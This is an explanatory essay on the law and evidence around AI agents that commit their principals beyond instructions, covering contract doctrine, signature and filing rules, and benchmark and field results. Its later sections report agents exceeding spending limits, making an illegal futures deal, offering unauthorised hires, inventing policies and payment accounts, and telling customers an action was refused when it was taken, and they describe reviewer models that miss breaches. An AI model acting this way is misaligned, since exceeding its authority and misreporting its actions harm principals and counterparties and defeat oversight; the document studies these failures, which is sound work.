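The agent's own records could matter too. Many AI agents produce working notes, and a vendor's agent might log, "buyer has probably misread the unit price". A human agent's knowledge usually counts as the principal's, but the majority in *Quoine* looked only at what people had known. The program in that case had fallen back on a preset price, however, and a court might reasonably treat a vendor as having been warned if its agent had recorded a suspected error.

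Mance's test would be easier to apply to language models because it does not require anyone to have made up their mind in advance. But it works best where there is a market price to compare with, and business software often has none because vendors negotiate different prices with different customers.

The majority also wrote that the parties had been content to abide by what the programs did, at least within their "programmed parameters". A company whose agent broke an explicit spending limit could argue that it never agreed to abide by such a purchase. The vendor would answer that an instruction in plain English is not a parameter in the judges' sense, since the software could ignore it.

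### Rules on unexpected actions

Under Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, a party cannot rely on an action by the other side's automated system if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and the party seeking to rely on it knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Countries that enact the law can leave this rule out.

According to UNCITRAL's guide, the drafters started from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output. Some thought a special rule was unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with national contract law, so the drafters made the rule optional. The parties can also agree to exclude it.

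The rule is aimed mainly at non-deterministic AI systems. It covers surprising results from a system working as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. It can cancel a single term and leave the rest of the contract in place, so a company might use it to challenge the 36-month length of a subscription without giving up the software.

Under Article 8, a court decides objectively what the user could have expected, and may consider the information available about how the system works. The more widely people know that AI agents sometimes exceed their instructions, the harder it is for a company using a language model to say that it could not have expected its agent to do so. The company could respond that the test applies to the particular action, and that knowing an agent makes errors is different from expecting it to agree to a three-year contract.

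Even if that response succeeded, the company in our example would probably fail to meet the second condition. The vendor saw a customer buy ordinary business software at an ordinary monthly price, so it had no reason to think the purchase would surprise the customer.

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* proposes separate rules for consumers who use AI-driven applications to make or perform contracts. The rules cover the design and supply of these assistants, the contracts made through them, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The institute adopted the rules in 2025, but they have no legal force unless lawmakers enact them, and they would not apply to a company buying for its business. The institute is separately drafting contract terms that businesses could use.

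Under existing law, EU consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, though there are exceptions, such as hotel bookings and custom-made goods. A consumer whose agent bought the wrong coat would not have to prove a mistake to cancel.

### Does UETA let users reverse their own agent's purchases?

Some commentators believe that US law already gives users a similar right. Stern and Greenwood write that section 10(2) of UETA lets customers reverse a shopping agent's transactions if the agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise says that individuals may avoid a transaction their agent made if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error.

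The text of section 10(2) is much narrower. It applies to an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The typical case is a shopper who means to order 100 widgets but types 1,000 into a seller's automated website (the electronic agent), which provides no chance to correct the number. When a user's own agent orders 100 mugs instead of one, the user has made no error in dealing with the seller's system.

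In the official comment, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws states that section 10(2) covers only errors made by individuals, which removes most of the remaining doubt. An error that results from the electronic agent is a "system error", to which section 10(1) or the general law of mistake applies.

A technology company usually supplies the shopping agent, so the agent might count as the electronic agent "of another person", which would support the broader reading. This argument could help a user who typed the wrong quantity into an assistant run by the seller. It is less useful against an independent seller, because section 10(2) requires the user to notify the person whose electronic agent was involved and return the goods to that person. It also would not cover an error that the agent made after receiving correct instructions.

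A company faces a further obstacle because section 10(2) protects an "individual", whereas UETA's wider term "person" includes companies. An employee who mistypes an order on a vendor's site might qualify, but no employee typed anything in our example.

Section 10(1) may be more useful to companies. It applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. The drafters say this covers machine errors, and the statute defines security procedures to include callbacks. If the company and the vendor had agreed that the vendor would phone to confirm any order above $25,000, and the vendor skipped the call, the company would have a plausible claim. The vendor could reply that the message arrived exactly as the agent wrote it, and that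 a bad purchasing decision is not an error in transmission.

Stern and Greenwood recommend that providers let customers review and correct a purchase before it becomes final. Customers who have that chance and let the purchase go ahead will find it harder to get out of it later. This advice does not depend on how Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2).

### After the company finds out

Section 10(2) also requires individuals who do qualify to tell the other side promptly when they discover an error and to say that they did not intend to be bound. They must take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if instructed, and must not have benefited from it. The drafters warn that access to information alone can count as a benefit.

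These steps also help a company that relies on mistake or lack of authority. In a clear notice, the company identifies the order, states that it does not accept it, and asks the vendor to stop work. Prompt notice matters because courts are less willing to undo a deal once the other side has changed its position. The company should also preserve the agent's instructions and logs as they stood at the time of the order.

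Notice can also reduce what the company owes if it turns out to be bound. Under US contract law, an injured party generally cannot recover losses it could have avoided with reasonable effort, a principle called *mitigation*. If the company objects on the second day and the vendor keeps engineers on the project for another month, the vendor will have difficulty recovering the cost of that month's work.

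An AI agent that still has access to the company's mailbox can undermine the company's objection to a contract by answering the vendor's next message with "Thanks, we look forward to getting started". A payment program can also undermine it by automatically paying the next invoice. The company has to stop both, but if it refuses to pay and a court later finds the contract valid, the company will have broken it. Some businesses instead pay while stating in writing that they dispute the contract.

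### Silence, use and ratification

A company that waits too long to object to an unauthorised deal may ratify it without meaning to. *Ratification* is a principal's acceptance, by words or conduct, of an earlier unauthorised act. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, it generally makes the act binding as if the principal had authorised it from the start.

A company can ratify a deal without formally deciding to. It can do so by staying silent when a reasonable person would expect it to object, or by keeping the benefit of the deal. If managers learn about the subscription and tell staff to carry on using the software, the vendor has a strong case that the company ratified it. The company also cannot ratify only part of the deal. It could not accept the first 12 months at the agreed price and reject the other 24 unless the vendor agreed.

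To ratify a commitment, the principal must know the material facts. An accounts clerk who pays a $4,000 invoice without seeing the contract does not know that the company has bought three years of software, and may have no power to approve such a purchase. But if the invoice reads "month 1 of 36", a court may decide that the company knew enough to investigate and took the risk of not doing so.

It is less clear whether software can ratify a deal. Suppose a second AI agent compares the invoice with the first agent's order, finds that they match, and pays. The vendor sees a payment from the company, but no person at the company knows about the purchase. A court that requires the principal to know about the deal should not call this ratification, but the vendor could still use the payment as evidence that the company's conduct made the first agent appear to have authority.

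Ratification fits poorly with the theory that an AI agent is only a tool, because on that theory the order was the company's own from the start and there is nothing to ratify. If a court finds that the original acceptance did not bind the company, the vendor can still argue that the company made a new contract by knowingly using the service at the quoted price. That contract might oblige the company to pay for the months it used the service, but not necessarily for all 36.

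### Who is left with the loss?

Mondaq calls the hardest disputes "misauthorized" transactions. In these, the principal delegated something to a genuine agent and the merchant may have acted in good faith, but the principal had not agreed to the result, such as an unwanted subscription or automatic renewal. The principal, the merchant, the AI platform and the payment company may each hold only part of the record, so the loss may fall on whoever cannot prove its version of events.

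Neither the company nor the vendor can sue the program, though either could sue a human agent who had exceeded instructions. If the company gets out of the contract, the vendor can claim only from the AI supplier, if from anyone, and it usually has no contract with that supplier. A judge may find it harder to release the company when that leaves an innocent vendor with the whole loss.

The company can try to recover from its AI supplier, but it will usually have accepted terms that limit what it can recover. These commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over some period, often a year. If the company pays $500 a month for its agent and the cap is 12 months' fees, it can recover at most $6,000, or about 4% of $144,000. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a term putting all responsibility on users may be open to challenge as unconscionable. That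 argument usually works better for consumers than for businesses.

A supplier that built the agent on another company's language model may have little protection of its own. Stern and Greenwood found that many model providers require the businesses that build agents to compensate them for certain claims, without offering the same in return. Some of those businesses also face unlimited liability for such claims.

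Insurance may not cover the loss. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and an unwanted software bill is neither. Crime policies usually require theft or fraud. Cyber policies often focus on intrusions and system failures, but the agent used a login the company had given it. Professional liability policies commonly exclude debts the insured took on by contract. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, has also introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective from January 2026. Coverage depends on each policy's wording, and some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors.

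Paying by credit card offers only limited help. US federal law restricts a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use, but use counts as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A company that gave its agent the card and then used the software would have trouble meeting that definition. The company might still get the charge reversed under the card network's own dispute rules, but that would not cancel the contract.

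### The $144,000 subscription after discovery

Suppose the company discovers the subscription on the second day, before anyone has used the software. None of the grounds for cancelling it looks strong under US law. The price is ordinary, and the vendor never saw the spending limit. The company can call the purchase a mistake, but a court would probably place the risk of that mistake on the company. Section 10(2) of UETA does not apply, and section 10(1) helps only if the two sides had agreed on a checking procedure.

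Prompt notice would still make it hard for the vendor to argue that the company ratified the contract, so the company could contest the agent's authority or rely on a missing signature. But if the contract is valid, prompt notice might not save the company much money. A software vendor can supply an extra customer at little cost, so a sale to another buyer would not replace the lost one, and the vendor could claim most of the $144,000 as lost profit.

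If the company finds out after its staff have used the software for a month, its position depends on who knew about the contract. Use by staff who didn't know how the company got the software is weak evidence of ratification, but use that continues for weeks after a manager has read the contract is much stronger evidence. The company should expect to pay $4,000 for the month it used, and the main dispute would be over the remaining $140,000.

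Many such disputes would probably end in a settlement. The vendor might accept a 12-month term to keep the customer and avoid a lawsuit, which would cost the company $48,000. Because that is still almost five times the agent's limit, someone with authority to spend that much would have to approve it.

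## Which signatures and filings does the law require a person to make?

The $144,000 subscription needed, at most, a signature that a court could treat as the company's. Some other documents need the signature of a particular human being. In the United States, these include tax returns, court papers, most patent correspondence and public companies' financial reports, and the person who signs one vouches for its contents.

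The law requires a person to sign because the recipient usually can't check the document's contents. A tax authority cannot audit every return, and investors don't usually see a company's ledgers. A named person who faces a fine, prison or the loss of a licence for a false document has a reason to check it first. These penalties don't give a program the same reason, because it has no money, liberty or career to lose.

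### Financial reports

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. Section 302, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make a company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify each annual and quarterly report. Each officer certifies, among other things, that:

- the officer has reviewed the report;
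- to the officer's knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and it presents the company's finances fairly;
- the certifying officers are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in them.

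Section 906, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, also requires the same two officers to state that the report complies fully with the securities law on periodic reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful. Section 302 has no criminal penalty of its own, but the SEC can sue over a false certification. Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, both officers must repay bonuses and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the original report.

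The SEC's rule, in the eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, forbids anyone to sign the certification for the officers under a power of attorney. A chief executive therefore may not authorise a human deputy to sign it, let alone software.

An agent could still assemble a report, type in the officers' names and submit it, provided that each officer had signed a separate authentication document. Names in an electronic filing appear only in type, so the rule in the eCFR's *Signatures* requires each signatory to sign this document, by hand or electronically, no later than the moment of filing, and the company to keep it for five years. Before first signing one electronically, an officer must sign a paper by hand, agreeing that their electronic signatures are legally equivalent to manual ones. The law firm BCLP's *Good News* (2020) adds that the signing process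 must require a credential that authenticates the individual and must record the time. If the agent also held an officer's credential and signed the authentication document itself, the company's records would look complete even though the officer had not vouched for the report.

In *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, Clemens also considers it unclear whether an AI purchasing agent's operating parameters would satisfy the officers' duty under section 302 to design and evaluate internal controls. The section doesn't require a person to approve every purchase, so a company can use such an agent and still comply. But the officers need some evidence that the agent's limits work. A 12-month limit that failed to stop a 36-month subscription is evidence that they don't, even if the $144,000 involved is too little to matter in a large company's accounts.

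### Tax returns

Section 6065 of the Internal Revenue Code generally requires U.S. federal tax returns to contain a declaration under penalties of perjury. On the standard forms, the signer declares that he or she has examined the return and its schedules and believes they are true, correct and complete. Individuals normally sign their own returns. For a corporation, section 6062 allows the president, vice-president, treasurer, assistant treasurer, chief accounting officer or any other authorised officer to sign. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act includes a nonbinding "Sense of the Senate" about chief executives signing corporate returns.

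A person who wilfully signs a return without believing it true in every material matter commits a felony under section 7206(1). The section's maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of $100,000, or $500,000 for a corporation, though a general sentencing statute can raise the fine for an individual.

Software already transmits most tax returns. When a paid preparer files electronically, the client commonly reviews the return and signs an authorisation, and the preparer then enters a number that serves as the client's signature. The tax rules are more flexible than the SEC's, because someone else may sign for an individual who is ill or has been abroad for a long time. The regulations call this person an "agent" in the legal sense of the word.

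### Court papers

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every pleading, written motion and other paper to be signed by at least one attorney of record, or by the party personally if they have no lawyer. A company can't sign for itself, because it may appear in federal court only through a lawyer.

Anyone who presents a paper to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose and that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The same certification covers the paper's factual claims, which must have evidence behind them or be likely to. A judge can punish a violation with a penalty, an order to pay the other side's legal fees, or a non-monetary order such as training, but only as far as needed to deter a repetition. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

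In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court explained that a lawyer who signs a court filing cannot leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate", because the signature represents that the signer has personally applied their judgment. A 1993 amendment to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 overturned a separate holding in the case, that judges could sanction only the signer and not the firm, but the Court's explanation of what a signature means still makes sense.

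Electronic filing has made signing much less personal. Under Rule 5(d)(3)(C), a filing counts as signed if it goes through the lawyer's electronic account, the lawyer authorised it, and the lawyer's name is in the signature block. If a lawyer gives an AI agent the login and tells it to file a brief as soon as the draft is finished, the lawyer has arguably signed the brief and certified its contents even though no person has read it.

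### Patent papers

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is stricter about who inserts the signature. Its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) explains how existing rules apply to AI. A natural person must sign nearly all correspondence and must enter the signature personally, so neither companies nor machines can sign it. Neither a secretary nor an AI tool may enter a patent attorney's signature, even on the attorney's instructions. An AI system cannot hold a USPTO.gov account, and a patent attorney cannot sponsor it for one as support staff.

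The signer makes much the same certification as under Rule 11. According to the guidance, relying only on an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry, so the signer has to review the paper. If the certification is false, the USPTO can strike the paper, end the proceedings, or refer a patent attorney for discipline. Knowingly false statements can also be a federal crime. In one case the guidance mentions, the USPTO suspended a practitioner for four years because he failed to correct the record after learning that he had filed an inaccurate declaration.

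The USPTO allows people to draft filings with AI and does not generally require them to disclose this. They must disclose it if the use of AI is material to whether the invention is patentable.

As of April 2026, the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources* page still listed the 2024 practice guidance as current. The USPTO has archived the February 2024 inventorship guidance that the practice guidance cites and replaced it with *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which tells examiners to reject all claims in an application that names an AI system as an inventor. The signature rules do not depend on either inventorship document, because they come from binding regulations. The practice guidance only explains those regulations and does not itself have the force of law.

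### Signatures and seals in the EU

The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 has separate terms for a person's signature and a company's. Under Article 3, a *signatory* is "a natural person who creates an electronic signature". A company cannot be a signatory, but it can create an *electronic seal*, which is evidence that a document came from the company and that nobody has altered it since.

The regulation gives the most legal weight to "qualified" signatures and seals, which require an approved device and a certificate from a supervised provider. A qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while a qualified seal creates only a presumption that the document is intact and its stated origin is correct.

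The rules on control also differ between signatures and seals. For an "advanced" signature, the grade below qualified, the signatory must be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep the signing key under his or her sole control. The equivalent rule for seals requires the company's control but omits the word "sole". That makes it practical for a company to have a server seal thousands of invoices overnight.

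An AI agent could apply the company's seal in the same way. The company would find it hard to deny that the document was its own, but the seal would not be any person's signature. Whether this matters depends on national law, because eIDAS does not govern the form of contracts. German law requires no particular form for an ordinary sale, so a sealed acceptance could suffice. Where German law requires writing and permits an electronic substitute, section 126a of the Civil Code requires a qualified electronic signature, so a seal is not enough. Section 623 excludes the electronic form for dismissing an employee, so a person has to sign on paper.

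US law on electronic transactions has no such division, because under UETA a company can itself be the signer.

### Notarised documents and wills

A notary usually certifies something about a human being. In the United States, a notary who takes an acknowledgment checks the identity of the person appearing and confirms that they acknowledge the signature. Most states now allow the person to appear by live video. When a company needs a notarised document, an officer or another human representative must appear on its behalf.

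In England, section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 requires a will to be signed by the testator (the person making it) or by "some other person" in the testator's presence and by the testator's direction. A program is not a person, so it can draft a will but not sign one. Two witnesses must be present together when the testator signs or acknowledges the signature. Many US states have similar rules. Some accept electronic wills but still require the testator to sign or direct another individual to do so.

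### Permission to file and the effect of a filing

If an agent without permission files a document that the law requires a person to sign, the authority may close an account or discipline a lawyer. The signature rule does not by itself determine these penalties or whether the filing takes effect. The filing's effect can decide whether the company has met a deadline or lost a right.

| What the agent does | Is this allowed? | Does the filing take effect? |
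| --- | --- | --- |
| Submits a US tax return that nobody has signed | No | Generally not, so late-filing penalties can build up |
| Files an unsigned paper in a US federal court | No | The court must strike it unless someone promptly signs it after being told |
| Inserts a patent attorney's signature on an amendment | No | The USPTO should refuse to enter it, if it notices |
| Uses an employee's USPTO.gov login to upload a paper that the attorney signed personally | No, because accounts are personal | Probably, because the signature is valid |
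| Files a notice that ends a lender's security, after the lender has approved the notice | Yes | Yes, even if the lender misunderstood it |

Courts forgive some missing signatures. In *Becker v. Montgomery* (2001), a prisoner typed his name on a notice of appeal but did not sign it by hand. The US Supreme Court let his appeal continue because he could add the signature later.

Tax law is harsher. In *Lucas v. Pilliod Lumber Co.* (1930), a company filed a return without the sworn statement required from its officers. The Supreme Court held that the return did not start the time limit for the government to assess more tax. A company whose agent files an unsigned return could therefore wrongly believe for years that the time limit has passed.

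A new patent application poses the opposite problem. According to USPTO guidance, an initial application doesn't require an account, and under US patent rules the written description can secure a filing date when the USPTO receives it, before the inventors have signed their oath. An agent could therefore secure a filing date for a flawed description. The applicant cannot add new matter to that description later, and a corrected application would have a later date, which can defeat it if a competitor has filed in the meantime.

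### The Motors Liquidation case

The most expensive example is the Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2015), which arose from a human mistake at General Motors' law firm. The case concerned the public notices that US lenders file when they take security over a borrower's property. If the borrower goes bankrupt, a lender with a notice on file can generally collect from that property before unsecured creditors. A UCC-3 termination statement cancels the notice. It doesn't need a signature, but under section 9-509 of the Uniform Commercial Code it is effective only if the lender of record "authorizes the filing".

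JPMorgan was the administrative agent for the lenders in two unrelated General Motors financings. One was a lease financing of about $300 million from 2001, secured by 12 pieces of real estate. The other was a loan of about $1.5 billion from 2006, made by a different group of lenders, for which JPMorgan had filed 28 notices. The most important notice covered, among other things, the equipment and fixtures at 42 General Motors facilities.

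In September 2008 General Motors prepared to repay the lease financing and asked its lawyers at Mayer Brown to draft the paperwork. The error went through these steps:

1. An associate at the firm asked a paralegal, who didn't know the transaction, to search for notices filed against General Motors in Delaware.
2. The search produced three file numbers. Two belonged to the lease financing and the third was the main notice for the $1.5 billion loan. Neither the associate nor the paralegal noticed.
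3. Mayer Brown listed all three on its closing checklist and drafted a termination statement for each.
4. It sent the checklist and drafts to a managing director at JPMorgan, who had signed the loan documents for the bank, and to JPMorgan's own lawyers at Simpson Thacher. One of those lawyers replied, "Nice job on the documents."
5. The same lawyer approved and signed an escrow agreement that identified the three notices by file number.
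6. General Motors repaid the lease financing on 30 October, and all three termination statements went on file.

Nobody noticed the mistake until General Motors went bankrupt in 2009. A committee of its unsecured creditors then argued that the main notice had ended, so JPMorgan's lenders had to share that property with the other creditors. JPMorgan replied that it had authorised Mayer Brown to end only the security for the lease.

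The bankruptcy court agreed with JPMorgan. Before ruling on the appeal, the Second Circuit asked the Delaware Supreme Court what the statute required a lender to authorise. That court answered that the lender only has to authorise the filing, and need not understand or intend its effect. It reasoned that lenders would have little incentive to check their filings if they could undo mistaken ones. It also reasoned, as quoted in the National Law Review, that people in commerce may assume a lender intends the plain consequences of a filing it has authorised.

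The Second Circuit then held that JPMorgan had given that authority. The bank never meant to end the security for the larger loan, but it and its lawyers had seen the termination statement, knew Mayer Brown would file it, and raised no objection. The mistake did not involve the other 27 notices, so the lenders kept some of their security. Some of the lenders later sued Mayer Brown, but another federal appeals court held in 2017 that the firm had represented General Motors and owed them no duty.

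If an AI agent had run the search and drafted the forms, and the same people had approved them, the result would almost certainly be the same. But suppose JPMorgan had told an agent to file termination statements whenever a borrower repaid a loan, and nobody had looked at the forms. The bank could then have argued much more convincingly that it had not authorised this one, because the $1.5 billion loan was still outstanding. The creditors would answer that the bank had put the agent in charge of filing and must accept what it filed. In a case like this, a careless human review can leave the principal worse off than no review, because the approval supplies the authority that the filing would otherwise have lacked.

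### Signing without reading

The lawyers and bankers in *Motors Liquidation* at least received the documents for review. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research but was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without having read any of the cases it cited.

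A chief executive can also sign a financial report without reading it. In a 2004 complaint, the SEC alleged that the boxing promoter Cedric Kushner signed his company's annual report and the Sarbanes-Oxley certification without reading either, relying on a director's assurance. According to the SEC, the company's auditors had not finished their work or agreed to the filing, and the company added forged electronic signatures to their unsigned drafts. The SEC alleged that the report misstated total assets by more than 100%. Its electronic filing system accepted the report.

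Kushner settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc., et al* (2005) records a $60,000 penalty and a permanent ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. He might have been harder to prosecute under section 906, which requires the officer to know that the report falls short, since someone who hasn't read it may not know. But section 302 makes officers certify that they have reviewed the report, so if they sign it unread, that part of the certification is false even if every figure is right. Rule 12.12 of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, is more direct, because a signature under it certifies that the signer has read the document and knows its contents.

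AI agents make it more tempting to sign documents without reading them, because they can produce long, plausible documents faster than anyone can check them. The USPTO requires anyone who signs a list of earlier patents and publications to have reviewed every item on it. If an agent compiles 300 items and each takes ten minutes to review, the signer has 50 hours of reading to do. The patent examiner cannot tell from the signature whether the signer did that reading.

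## How often do AI agents commit to things outside their instructions?

In published tests, agents broke an explicit limit in under 1% to almost 20% of runs, depending on the model, the rule and the difficulty of the test. These tests did not measure ordinary business purchasing, so a company can't use them to estimate how likely its agent is to accept something like the $144,000 subscription. They are more useful for showing how breaches happen. An agent may misread its instructions, invent a policy, give in to manipulation by the counterparty, or exceed its permission to finish a task, and each needs a different remedy.

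### Trials with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI agent ran a small shop in the AI company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to deal with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its instructions were to make a profit.

Employees talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and many people then used the discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius then announced it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

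Anthropic's published instructions do not forbid discounts. A shopkeeper can normally set prices, so an outside customer would probably have been entitled to keep most of these bargains.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. By the end, it rarely had a loss-making week.

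Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The new agent refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

Both agents were also willing to make an illegal contract. An employee proposed fixing a price now for a large quantity of onions in January. The chief-executive agent suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Neither agent raised a legal problem, although the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States. The agents dropped the plan after another employee told them about the law.

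In another exchange, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. When an employee pointed this out, it replied that the chief-executive agent would have had to approve the job anyway.

These incidents do not give a failure rate. Many of the customers were trying to make the agent misbehave, unlike most customers of an ordinary shop. In the second phase, Claudius also had no access to a payment interface and had to go through a person to buy anything, so the trial tested what it would promise more than what it would buy.

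A later trial, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), removed the human check. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 then traded for them on Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees exchanged the goods.

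Most participants were satisfied, but one person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, so his agent may never have learned about the first snowboard. It probably followed its instructions, even though he did not need what it bought.

Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some participants had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, but participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. A principal who needs to object promptly to a bad deal may therefore not notice that they have one.

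### Budgets in simulated negotiations

Simulated deals have no legal effect, but researchers can run thousands of them and count how often the agents break their instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of AI agents negotiate over real products such as cars, electronics and houses. They instructed the buyer to reject any price above its budget and the seller to reject any price below an estimated wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles, with 50 products and five budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

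| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below wholesale cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyer agents exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price, so the averages understate the risk at those budgets. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides, and the agents should have ended the negotiation without a deal.

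OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer but exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Another model classified whether each conversation had ended in a deal, so some of the breaches may be scoring errors. Newer models have replaced all nine models tested, and their breach rates could be quite different.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents ordered from restaurants and contractors on behalf of customers. Their instructions were to meet all of a customer's requirements at the lowest price. Every model accepted the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so under some conditions. An agent that pays before other offers arrive can't know it has found the lowest price, and in a real market the payment would usually complete the contract.

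### Company policy in customer service

The tau-bench family of benchmarks tests whether customer-service agents follow company policy. An agent receives a written policy, talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a database. Some tasks in the current version, tau2-bench, require the agent to refuse a request, while others require it to make the right change (*PolicyGuide*, 2026).

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 90 of the airline and retail tasks repeatedly, for 2,160 conversations in total. The agents used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from April 2025. On tasks that called for no change, agents without extra safeguards still made a change in 11.1% of conversations. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the retailer. In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy did not allow it.

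These percentages include conversations in which a change was the right response, so the failure rate must have been higher among requests that the agent should have refused. Scores from different versions of the benchmark may not be comparable, because a later release corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated retail bank whose rules paraphrase EU law on credit, payments and other services. Four open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, each handled 156 cases in five set-ups. The models broke a rule in 9.6% of cases when they used one tool at a time and had the bank's manual. They were medium-sized and had their reasoning mode switched off, so the strongest models might do better.

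Adding a reviewer that approved or blocked each action before it took effect reduced the rate to 6.4% without increasing refusals of legitimate requests. The reviewer was the same model, working from the manual and the conversation.

Im had less success with automated checks, which did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. They also rejected some valid requests because the summary sent to the checking model left out facts such as the order status and whether the customer had proved their identity. Anthropic's chief-executive agent was also a weak check. A company that uses one model to supervise another should therefore test the supervising model too, and check what information it receives.

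Checking conversations afterwards can miss many breaches. In Im's experiment, a model that read the transcripts approved 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark's own scoring had failed. Two people, one of them Im, reviewed a sample of 120 conversations and found 11 forbidden changes, all of which the model had approved. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did, but it used part of the benchmark's answer key.

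An agent can also reach the right outcome without following the required process. *CXBench* (2026) scores outcome and process separately, since an agent might correctly process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. Huyut cites *CXBench*'s finding that 80.1% of runs with the right outcome had not followed the required process. When an agent makes a commitment, the skipped step may be the confirmation that would have caught a mistake.

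### Misread instructions

The most common failures in Huyut's bank involved rules that required counting days. One rule let customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, counted from the day after signing. Customers gave calendar dates, so the agent had to work out how much time had passed. Across the five set-ups, agents handled 67% to 71% of the withdrawal cases correctly. The reviewer made no difference to these cases, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates.

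Agents also broke rules more often when they hadn't seen the relevant policy. In one set-up, the agent had to search for the bank's policy instead of receiving all of it at the start. It broke a rule in 17.1% of cases when its searches failed to find a relevant section, compared with 10.3% when they succeeded.

A misreading could partly explain the $144,000 subscription. The agent may have compared only the monthly charge with its spending limit, though it would also have had to overlook the 12-month maximum. A simple program can catch this kind of error by multiplying the monthly price by the number of months and comparing the result with the limit, provided the company has said whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole contract.

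### Invented policy

An agent can also make up a rule or a fact that appears nowhere in its instructions. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional Simpson family's address. In a more ordinary example, the Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a refund right that the airline's policy did not give him.

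A benchmark that checks only database changes will miss these statements, even though a customer may rely on them. Huyut compared what the agents did with what they told customers and found, in an exploratory analysis, that 26% of the violations came with a message denying the action the agent had just taken. For example, a customer might read that the bank had refused to cancel a loan when the bank's records showed the loan as cancelled. Anyone who checked only the conversation would have concluded that the agent had followed the rules.

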